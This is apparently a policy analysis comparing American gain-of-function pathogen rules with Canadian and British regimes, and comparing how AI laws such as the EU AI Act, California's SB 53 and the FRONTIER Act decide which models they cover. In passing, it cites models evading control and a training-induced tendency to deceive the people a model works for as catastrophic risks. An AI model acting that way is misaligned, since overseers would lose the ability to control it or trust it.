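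In June, NIH (2025) required the suspension of projects in the United States that met the order's definition, and the termination of those in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. A senior NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

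Tuberculosis is a surprising focus for a policy on research that could cause a catastrophe. It killed about 1.3 million people in a year, according to Treatment Action Group, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists do not generally regard it as a likely cause of an explosive outbreak. The 2012 policy did not include it among its 15 agents, and the 2024 policy expressly left it off a longer list. The agent condition in both policies therefore excluded tuberculosis research without any assessment of its possible outcomes.

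Without that condition, whether a study was flagged depended on its possible outcomes. NIH flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists drugs and evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. The group advocates for the research, so its description is not neutral. But if it is even roughly right, NIH failed to distinguish studying an outcome from trying to produce it.

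Two accounts of how the list of projects came about agree that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, expanded it beyond what agency staff had selected. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. NIH replied, in a response reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff had correctly identified projects that might fall under the definition, but had then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

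Both sides say that experts narrowed the list and that a senior official overruled them, but they disagree about whether the experts should have been making that judgment. A rule based on risk factors needs expert judgment to distinguish dangerous projects from those that merely resemble them. Without it, people applying a list of outcomes would just be matching keywords.

The suspensions are not a fair test of the 2026 policy, because NIH was carrying out an order quickly, without the independent review body or the definition of "has the potential" that the policy provides. But the pause lasted longer than intended. The White House had already missed its deadline for a replacement policy when Reason reported on the matter in September 2025, and the replacement took another ten months.

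According to a report in *Science*, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), NIH said that the 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain suspended under the new policy. About half of them involved tuberculosis. The suspension of others puzzled scientists because those projects studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses directly. NIH has since paused at least several more projects.

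The American Society for Microbiology led a letter protesting the suspensions. The signatories argued that the research was already under close scrutiny and that stopping it would delay treatments and diagnostic tests.

### Too lax or too strict

The US Government presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several "complex and subjective policies". This fairly describes the structure, since four earlier documents have become one and a single body will review projects for every agency. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that no earlier policy explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research.

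The standard may be unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told *Science* that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which carries an extract from the *Science* article, also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University. She thinks the policy is meant to put "a chill" on all infectious disease research.

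Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he wants strict rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the guidance before it. That policy used a list to define much of what it covered. His change of view between the two policies suggests that he objects to loose wording, and that the list supplied some of the 2024 policy's precision.

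Both of his extremes are possible under the same text. A researcher who wants to proceed can decide that a risk is not "substantial", that any harm is unlikely to be "significant" and that the medical benefits outweigh it. An official who fears blame can decide that nearly any work on a pathogen "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. Because the researcher decides before officials do, the policy could be lax for researchers who trust their own judgment and strict for those who attract attention.

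ASM (2026) calls the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and points out that broad definitions come with high penalties, including up to five years without federal life sciences funding. Gronvall and Lipsitch both worry that uncertainty will lead scientists to avoid low-risk work. Gronvall adds that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce.

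In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in facilities and training to make such research safe instead of risking a ban on it. He objects more to the prohibition than to the seven outcomes that trigger it. If a government kept those outcomes but required a license instead of prohibiting the research, that would answer much of Segal's criticism but not Lipsitch's.

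Detailed guidance could answer many of these complaints. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. The policy itself is inconsistent on the second deadline, since its opening section allows 180 days. Counting from the policy's public release on July 28, the review body was due on October 26 and the guidance, under the 120-day limit, on November 25. No announcement of either was readily visible in early December 2026, though agencies may have acted without much publicity. NIH will not process the suspended projects until both are in place.

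### What the policy leaves alone

The select agent rules and export controls stay in force, so a project to make plague bacteria resistant to treatment could fall under both the list and the seven outcomes.

Privately funded research is mostly outside the policy. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, though not doing so may affect its chances of federal funding later. A university that receives federal money for life sciences research must evaluate all such research, including privately sponsored projects, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder each year. But the ban itself applies to federal funds. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation, and the options are left to a working group.

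The policy does not prohibit purely computational research either, unless it involves an entity of concern. Scientists may develop and use software that designs new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such a design, if the work would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

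This boundary makes sense if the danger is an organism escaping from a laboratory, since a computer file cannot infect anyone, but less sense for the "information hazard" that the same policy counts as a harm. A detailed design for a more dangerous virus could be such a hazard before anybody built the virus, yet the policy would cover the design only when somebody applied for money to build it.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

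Canada regulates pathogens through a statute, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, so the rules apply regardless of who funds the research. Since December 2015, universities and companies have needed a license to work with covered human pathogens, with some exemptions.

The Act's schedules name many human pathogens, which makes common cases quick to decide, but the Act also covers any unnamed microorganism that falls into Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. An organism's risk group depends on how dangerous it is to an infected person and to the public, including how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. If a scientist modified a harmless microbe until it fitted the description of Risk Group 3, working with it would require a license even though the schedules didn't name it. Toxins are covered only if the schedules name them.

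Applicants for a research license must also submit a plan for overseeing biosafety and biosecurity risks. The plan must address dual-use risks by explaining how the institution will notice that a project's results could be misused and who will then act. The government so examines the institution's system for catching dangerous projects and leaves most judgments about individual experiments to the institution.

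Canada imposes stricter duties for a short list of "security sensitive" agents, including security clearance for people with access to them. The list is based largely on the Australia Group's export-control list. It is Canada's closest equivalent to the US select agent list, but its agents account for only about 0.2 percent of the work regulated under Canada's broader scheme.

The United Kingdom's rule applies to work that uses a particular technique, genetic modification. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone planning to work with a genetically modified microorganism in a laboratory must first assess the risks to human health and the environment. Assessors consider the severity and likelihood of each possible harm. Under British guidance they also combine the two, which the American definition does not require. They use the result to place the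 work in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk.

The class determines what the scientist must do next. For the lowest class, a laboratory only has to notify the authorities that it will use its premises for such work. Each class 2 project needs its own notification, and work in the top two classes cannot start without official consent. If the class is in doubt, the stricter measures apply unless the authorities accept evidence that lighter ones are enough. The American policy has no such rule for doubtful cases.

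The British trigger therefore requires almost no prediction, because a scientist knows whether a project involves genetic modification. The forecast of danger comes afterwards and determines the precautions. If it is somewhat wrong, the laboratory will have too much or too little containment, which is serious but often correctable. Under the American policy, a similar forecast determines whether the government may fund the work at all.

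A British laboratory that wanted to modify the tuberculosis bacterium to study drug resistance would normally need consent and a high level of containment, and could then go ahead. A Canadian laboratory would need a license for Risk Group 3 and an oversight plan. Neither country's rules would require officials to decide whether the project belonged to a category of forbidden research. The American projects have been held up over that question since 2025.

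The weakness of the British approach is that the technique used in a project is an imperfect guide to its danger. Anderson-Samways and Acharya inferred that the contained-use rules do not cover someone who makes a virus more dangerous without genetic engineering. Other workplace safety rules would still require an assessment, as they do for any work that exposes people to harmful microbes, but the project would not go through the consent procedure designed for modified organisms.

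American biosafety guidelines have a similar gap, since they apply to institutions that do research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on "biohazards" in general. It would cover unmodified agents that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, and toxins, wherever they pose a known or potential risk to human health. Public comments closed on October 19. If NIH adopts the draft, local biosafety committees will also have to start by asking whether research involves a hazard instead of which method it uses, though if it does, they will supervise the research, not ban it.

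## What AI laws now use to decide which models they cover

Pathogen rules define what they cover by naming organisms, outcomes or techniques, while AI laws mostly use the purpose a system is sold for, the computing power used to train it, or the size of its developer. Of the main laws in force, only the European Union's AI Act makes a model's capabilities part of the legal test, and even that test relies mostly on a compute threshold.

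The table compares those laws with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill before Congress in late 2026.

| Law | What it measures | Who measures it, and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Whether the system's intended purpose is a listed use | The company that provides the system, before selling it | Manage risks, check training data, keep records, arrange human oversight |
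| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will; the Commission can also designate a model | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; annual revenue above $500 million for stricter duties | The developer, from the start of training | Report on new models and on incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
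| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The developer; duties start in 2027 | Much the same as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure set by decree | The developer, adding up all training | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; revenue and AI spending for stricter duties | The developer, from the start of training, with its size checked monthly | Reports from all; a framework and yearly audit from large developers; outside verification of very large ones |

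### Lists of uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries are fairly specific. Under employment, for example, the annex lists systems for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Classification depends on the purpose stated in the provider's instructions and sales material, so a company can usually classify its product by comparing that purpose with the list.

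Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons, and it cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. Laboratories make a similar judgment under the select agent list when they decide whether their Newcastle disease virus is virulent, but a test in chicks settles that question.

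The Commission can change the list without new legislation. Under Article 7, it may add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, including how many people the system affects, how autonomously it acts, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out of its decisions or reverse them, and what benefits it brings. To remove a use, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

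American officials maintain the select agent list much as the European Commission maintains the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the CDC can add any pathogen that meets its criteria, while the Commission cannot add a ninth area to the Act's eight. None of the eight covers weapons or models that escape their developers' control. If a new danger of that kind appeared, the Commission would have to rely on the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models or ask the legislature to amend the Act.

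The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, were mainly about timing. They would postpone the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The proposal did not change the eight areas or the compute threshold.

Lists of uses can become very broad if their entries are loosely worded. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709. It would have covered AI decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs or services, including minor decisions made along the way. An employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the post. Annex III also covers targeted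 job advertisements, but it names them explicitly.

Their more basic objections are that legislators can't foresee how people will use a general-purpose model, and that customers can do little about dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive the people a model works for.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should focus on how general-purpose models are used and the effects of those uses, and use technical proxies sparingly. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A rule for the model as a whole can therefore only be based on technical properties such as compute or size, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm.

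This argument is persuasive for harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring, where there is an employer to regulate. It is much less persuasive for weapons, because someone who uses a model to design a pathogen will not file an impact assessment. Preventing that requires regulating whoever makes or supplies the model.

### The European capability test

The European Act's test for systemic risk in general-purpose models depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

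The risk factor in the European definition is unusual because it depends on how a model compares with its competitors. The American definition of DGOF research, by contrast, covers work on a virus that could seriously harm society, regardless of what other viruses can do. Suppose the leading models learn to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and a year later a much weaker model can do so too. The weaker model is as dangerous in this respect as the leaders were, but it may not meet the definition because the leaders have improved since then. The most advanced models of 2020 would have met it, though hardly anyone thought they could cause a catastrophe.

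Companies rarely need to settle whether a model has high-impact capabilities, because Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's actual properties matter mainly when its developer argues that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk despite passing this threshold. The European Commission then decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII gives it seven criteria:

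- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is
- its reach in the European market
- the number of registered users

Only the evaluations directly measure what a model can do. Reach and user numbers indicate how many people a failure could affect. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By that measure, a popular but mediocre model could qualify more easily than a dangerous one with few users.

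Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This is the nearest thing in AI law to the select agent list, but being listed usually doesn't create the legal duties. A laboratory has to register plague bacteria because they are on the list, whereas a model that passes the compute threshold is listed because the Act already covers it. Its developer would have the same duties if an official left the model off by mistake. The exception is a model that the Commission designates individually, because that decision does create the duties, as it does when the CDC lists a pathogen.

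### Counting compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they train anything, which is much of its appeal to lawmakers. For most language models a simple approximation works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ (200 billion) parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ (15 trillion) tokens, therefore needs about

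6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of training compute is nearly twice the European threshold and less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations that American lawmakers and South Korea have chosen. The developer would have to notify the Commission and test the model for systemic risks in Europe, but the same model would not count as a frontier model in California. To reach 10²⁶ with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the developer would need about 470 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens.

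The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then train models further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that this later training took perhaps 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and that many observers expected the share to grow. If a main run uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later training makes up 15 percent of the total, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule with a 10²⁶ threshold would then cover the model only if later training counts toward the threshold.

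California's definition, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. It also covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, so the rule can apply before the threshold is reached.

Other questions about how to count compute are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer has to restart. If a model keeps learning after its release, everything it does might count as training. And if a covered model produces a more efficient design that its developer uses to train a second model with less compute, should the second model be covered because of its origin? The European Act's preamble counts the generation of artificial data, but the American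 definitions do not mention it. Two laws with the same threshold could therefore cover different models, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below whichever threshold they could.

A threshold can still work, because a developer that uses several times the limit is covered under any counting method. But the number in a statute is less exact than it looks. How closely the total tracks danger is a separate question.

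The American states have largely copied one another. New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor agreed to sign it that December with changes that brought it close to California's law. The first version also covered models "distilled" from a frontier model, or trained on its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million, which addressed one way to make a capable model cheaply. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits.

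South Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to the legislature. The act also lists "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, so South Korea, like the EU, uses both a compute threshold and a list of uses.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that also covered topics such as AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day.

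The bill defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later training. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained or "initiated the training" of a frontier model is a frontier developer. Unlike California's law, the bill does not mention how much compute a developer intends to use. The "initiated the training" wording presumably has the same effect, but a company halfway to 10²⁶ operations could argue that it has no frontier model yet.

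The bill then sorts developers by size, counting their affiliates and looking back over 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. An earlier draft used revenue above $500 million to define large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Spending is a better measure than revenue here, because an AI company can train very powerful models long before it sells much. Because the bill requires both, a start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $40 million would be in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework.

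The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill a "risk-based framework". The bill's coverage is based entirely on proxies for risk, namely compute and money, while its duties address risk directly. A large developer must set its own risk thresholds and assess whether each frontier model has "a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and its findings are supposed to determine what it does next. To meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, the model would have to contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by helping to make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

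A very large developer must also hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The 2026 policy on pathogen research never clearly requires its reviewers to make this comparison.

Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must set the thresholds to cover all developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, allowing for advances in algorithms and hardware. But the official can only increase the thresholds, even though better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which could be a reason to lower them. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring models of that size under the rule,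 and Congress would have to amend the law.

A 2025 bill would have left officials even less room to change the definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it had the same threshold, and any new definition the Secretary of Energy proposed would have needed Congress's approval by joint resolution. Congress seems to worry more that officials will extend such rules than that the rules will go out of date.

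If the FRONTIER Act passed, its trigger would largely replace those of the states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act is meant to displace. Rival proposals are less definite about coverage. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, but the draft's text had not been published at the time. Taken literally, that would be a relative test like the European one. In November three House members announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would leave states free to set stricter rules. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "real guardrails on frontier models"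 without defining which models those are.

### The gap for biological models

Some AI models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. Scientists use them to design vaccines and crops, but somebody might use one to make a pathogen more transmissible or harder to treat. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains that these models need less computing power than large language models because their tasks and training data are narrower. A computing-power threshold designed for chatbots will therefore usually miss them.

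President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act has a separate biological threshold.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, released in February 2025, gives an idea of the scale. It has about 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the same approximation,

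6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than twenty times the threshold in the rescinded order, but less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. As a precaution, the developers kept viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants out of the training data.

Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to close the gap, because the FRONTIER Act applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and designed for generality. California's definition is nearly the same. A model that reads and writes only DNA probably fails that test however much compute it uses, so its developer would not be covered, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions biological weapons.

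Europe has the same difficulty. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 make it doubtful that the EU's rules for generative AI cover biological design tools, although NTI describes them as covered. The guidelines' indicative criterion for a general-purpose model requires both more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A DNA model has none of these abilities. Annex XIII does mention biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider when designating a model, but only a general-purpose model can be designated. Because the guidelines are indicative, the Commission could decide otherwise in a particular case.

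NTI suggests that policymakers consider the amount and kind of training data as well as the compute. The 2023 order did this crudely by singling out models trained mainly on biological sequences. That condition is closer to a risk factor than compute is, and a developer can still check it before training begins. But it would also cover many harmless models, such as one that predicts crop yields from plant genes, so it makes more sense as a trigger for reporting than for a ban.

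### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws cover companies instead of models. Their sample text would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. The regulator would look at everything the company does that could create frontier risks, including how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models.

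One objection to technical proxies is that AI models are changing too fast for any of them to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power when a user asked a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. In mathematics and coding, o1-mini outperformed many of the leading models, yet it was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold that California was then considering. The objection doesn't apply to proxies in general. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, and a legislator without technical training can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods.

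Some risks have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the algorithm behind its next model, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the legal threshold. Or it might have one model that is very capable of acting autonomously but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge, though neither might be very dangerous alone. For a similar reason, American regulators supervise banks as whole businesses, since a failure anywhere in a bank can quickly make a sound product risky, while they approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it is made.

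A law that applied only to models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them, and the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about such properties. This objection to capability triggers matters most for anyone who wants to regulate AI by risk factors. The American pathogen policy partly avoids the problem because its coverage depends on what experts would expect from an experiment, so a researcher gains little from ignorance. A rule for AI could be worded the same way, but it would need experts to agree on what to expect.

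One objection to a spending trigger is that it misses small developers. The Arc Institute would be far below the $1 billion threshold, and so would a company that distilled a leading model or modified one with public weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this partly an advantage, because it spares start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Whether it is an advantage depends on which danger the law is meant to address. A new capability will probably appear first at a company that spends billions, which a spending trigger would cover. But as costs fall, smaller developers can reproduce that capability, so the trigger gets worse at covering it every year.

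The trigger also needs a definition of the research that counts. The sample text defines it as research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models with, among other things, adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical human's. Someone would have to judge what a company is trying to build, so the trigger would still depend partly on a judgment about capabilities. Accountants would also have to decide which salaries and computers to include, but those decisions would matter less if only a handful of companies spend anything near $1 billion, since most of them will be far above the threshold.

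Company-based rules also leave the regulator to work out which of a company's models need attention. A large developer may have dozens, most of them harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements would still concern the properties of particular models, and they want company-based rules to take priority over other kinds without fully replacing them. Wang and colleagues think that risk arises mainly in how people use AI, so they would presumably see a rule about the developer's size as even less closely related to harm than a rule about compute.

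The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of the proposal. A company's size determines its duties only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the size test narrows coverage instead of widening it. The Act would not cover a company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models, even though a spending trigger was meant to cover such companies.

### Rules that name an AI system

Governments sometimes act against an AI system by name. In 2025, Australia and several American states barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices over data security concerns. These bans restrict what officials may install and don't regulate how models are developed. Apart from the Commission's power to designate individual models, the laws on AI development contain almost nothing like the select agent list. Replacing lists with risk factors in AI law would therefore mainly mean replacing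 lists of *uses*, such as Annex III, and the compute, revenue and spending thresholds used as proxies for danger.

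## Whether danger can be predicted before it exists

Any rule based on risk factors depends on a forecast, whether a researcher's about an experiment or a developer's about a model. In 2010 a National Research Council committee examined how well scientists could make such forecasts about pathogens. It found that it was feasible to classify a DNA sequence by whether it belongs to a known group, but not to predict what an organism carrying that sequence would do.

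### Recognizing a sequence and predicting its effects

If scientists found an unfamiliar virus resembling influenza, software would recognize its genes immediately because databases hold tens of thousands of related sequences, the National Research Council explained. But nobody could tell from the sequence whether the virus would make people severely ill or whether a particular vaccine would protect them, because those traits depend on a few small genetic changes that evolve quickly. In many influenza viruses, a short section of one protein gives a fair indication of severity. The 1918 virus has the version of this section usually found in mild strains, yet it caused a pandemic that killed some 50 million people.

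Counting a virus's harmful genes doesn't predict how dangerous it is to people. The smallpox virus has 64 genes in the family that helps it cause disease. Camelpox virus has a similar number but does not make people ill. Cowpox virus has more, yet it causes only a local sore in humans, which is why Edward Jenner could use it to vaccinate against smallpox.

Prediction is hard because the harm a microbe does depends on its host and surroundings as well as its genes. The committee ranked biological predictions by difficulty. Predictions about a single protein are the easiest, followed by those about a group of proteins that work together, then a whole organism in a controlled environment. The hardest are about two or more organisms interacting in nature, which is the level at which the ability to cause disease and spread arises. In 2010 scientists could at best predict the function of a single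 protein.

The committee had two other objections that would remain even if biologists solved this problem. First, danger is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line. One microbe may be deadly but spread poorly, while another spreads easily and causes only mild illness. Second, some grounds for listing an agent are not biological. The National Research Council mentions economic impact, intelligence data, public perception and the availability of countermeasures. For example, a new vaccine can make an agent less of a threat even though the agent's DNA hasn't changed.

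Not all of these objections count against risk-factor-based regulation. The point about non-biological grounds shows that nobody can predict from a genome whether an agent belongs on the select agent list, but a rule without a list doesn't require that prediction. The point about degree applies to every rule that draws a line, including a list. Only the first objection is about forecasting itself, and a scientist planning an experiment knows more than the sequence, including how the starting organism behaves in people and what change the experiment is meant to produce.

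The committee itself relied on predictions about small changes to something familiar, and it never called such predictions impossible. It recommended a clear boundary around each name on the list, wide enough to include modified versions that experts reasonably believe would probably act like the original. Under the 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, researchers are expected to make similar predictions.

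To draw those boundaries, experts would write a parts list for each agent and specify how similar each part of a new sequence must be to the known one. The 82 agents then on the list would require 82 parts lists and several thousand profiles of individual parts. A laboratory could then determine whether any sequence counts as a listed agent, but only an experiment can establish whether the sequence could produce a living, infectious organism.

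### The yellow flag proposal

The committee expected forecasts to improve slowly and always be probabilistic. It doubted that they would ever be certain enough for the select agent rules, under which a violation can bring up to ten years in prison. So it described a "yellow flag" system, a gentler way to use uncertain evidence about sequences of concern that are not themselves select agents.

The system would combine a central database of sequences, notes on what experiments have shown about each one, a process for scientists to review that evidence, and a flag on the sequences that worry them. If a customer ordered a gene that makes a familiar bacterium more harmful, the DNA company would see the flag and contact the customer to check that the order was legitimate and that the customer knew what it contained. The flag would not make the order illegal. Reviewers could remove it if the customer's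 research later showed that the gene was harmless, or consider the agent for the list if the gene proved worse than expected. With central reporting, officials might also notice someone who had split an order for the genome of a listed virus between two companies.

The committee offered this for consideration but did not recommend it, partly because it had not studied the costs. It also acknowledged that a database of worrying sequences could help an attacker, though it thought the added risk was small because scientists had already published the information.

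The National Research Council was much more worried about research into prediction itself. Anyone who can reliably predict from a genome how dangerous a virus will be can also test thousands of altered genomes on a computer and keep the most dangerous. "Prediction and design go hand in hand", the Council warned. It advised against any research program aimed solely at predicting the traits of select agents, and suggested that regulators watch general biology and wait. It thought the time for a predictive system might be decades away, or even more than a century.

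### What AI has changed in biology

AI has already made part of that estimate out of date. In the 2008 round of a contest for predicting protein shapes, entrants produced at least one good model for only 5 of the 13 proteins that had no known relative to copy from. By the 2020 round, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The researchers started from a known virus, but in 2010 the committee had counted the design of even single proteins among the field's first modest successes.

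These advances are at the easier end of the committee's ranking. A virus in a dish of bacteria is a far simpler system than a respiratory virus in a city, and neither result shows that AI can predict from a genome how a new virus would spread among people. Still, the pace of progress suggests that the estimate of "more than a century" was too cautious.

The committee's warning about design has held up better. Evo 2's developers left a gap in its training data to prevent misuse, but that gap presumably also makes the model worse at recognizing a dangerous virus, and so less useful to a regulator who wants to screen new sequences.

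### Before training an AI model

Checking a planned AI model's compute against a legal threshold is a kind of classification, whereas working out what the model will be able to do requires prediction.

Developers make such predictions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs and extended to large ones. They work well for predicting a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. But a regulator wants to know what a model can do, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in their abilities.

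In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether AI abilities could be forecast at all. Some had found "emergent" abilities, on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Others replied that the jump often came from the scoring method, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. For example, if a task has 20 steps and any mistake counts as failure, a model that gets each step right 85 percent of the time succeeds in about 4 percent of attempts (0.85²⁰). A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in about 82 percent.

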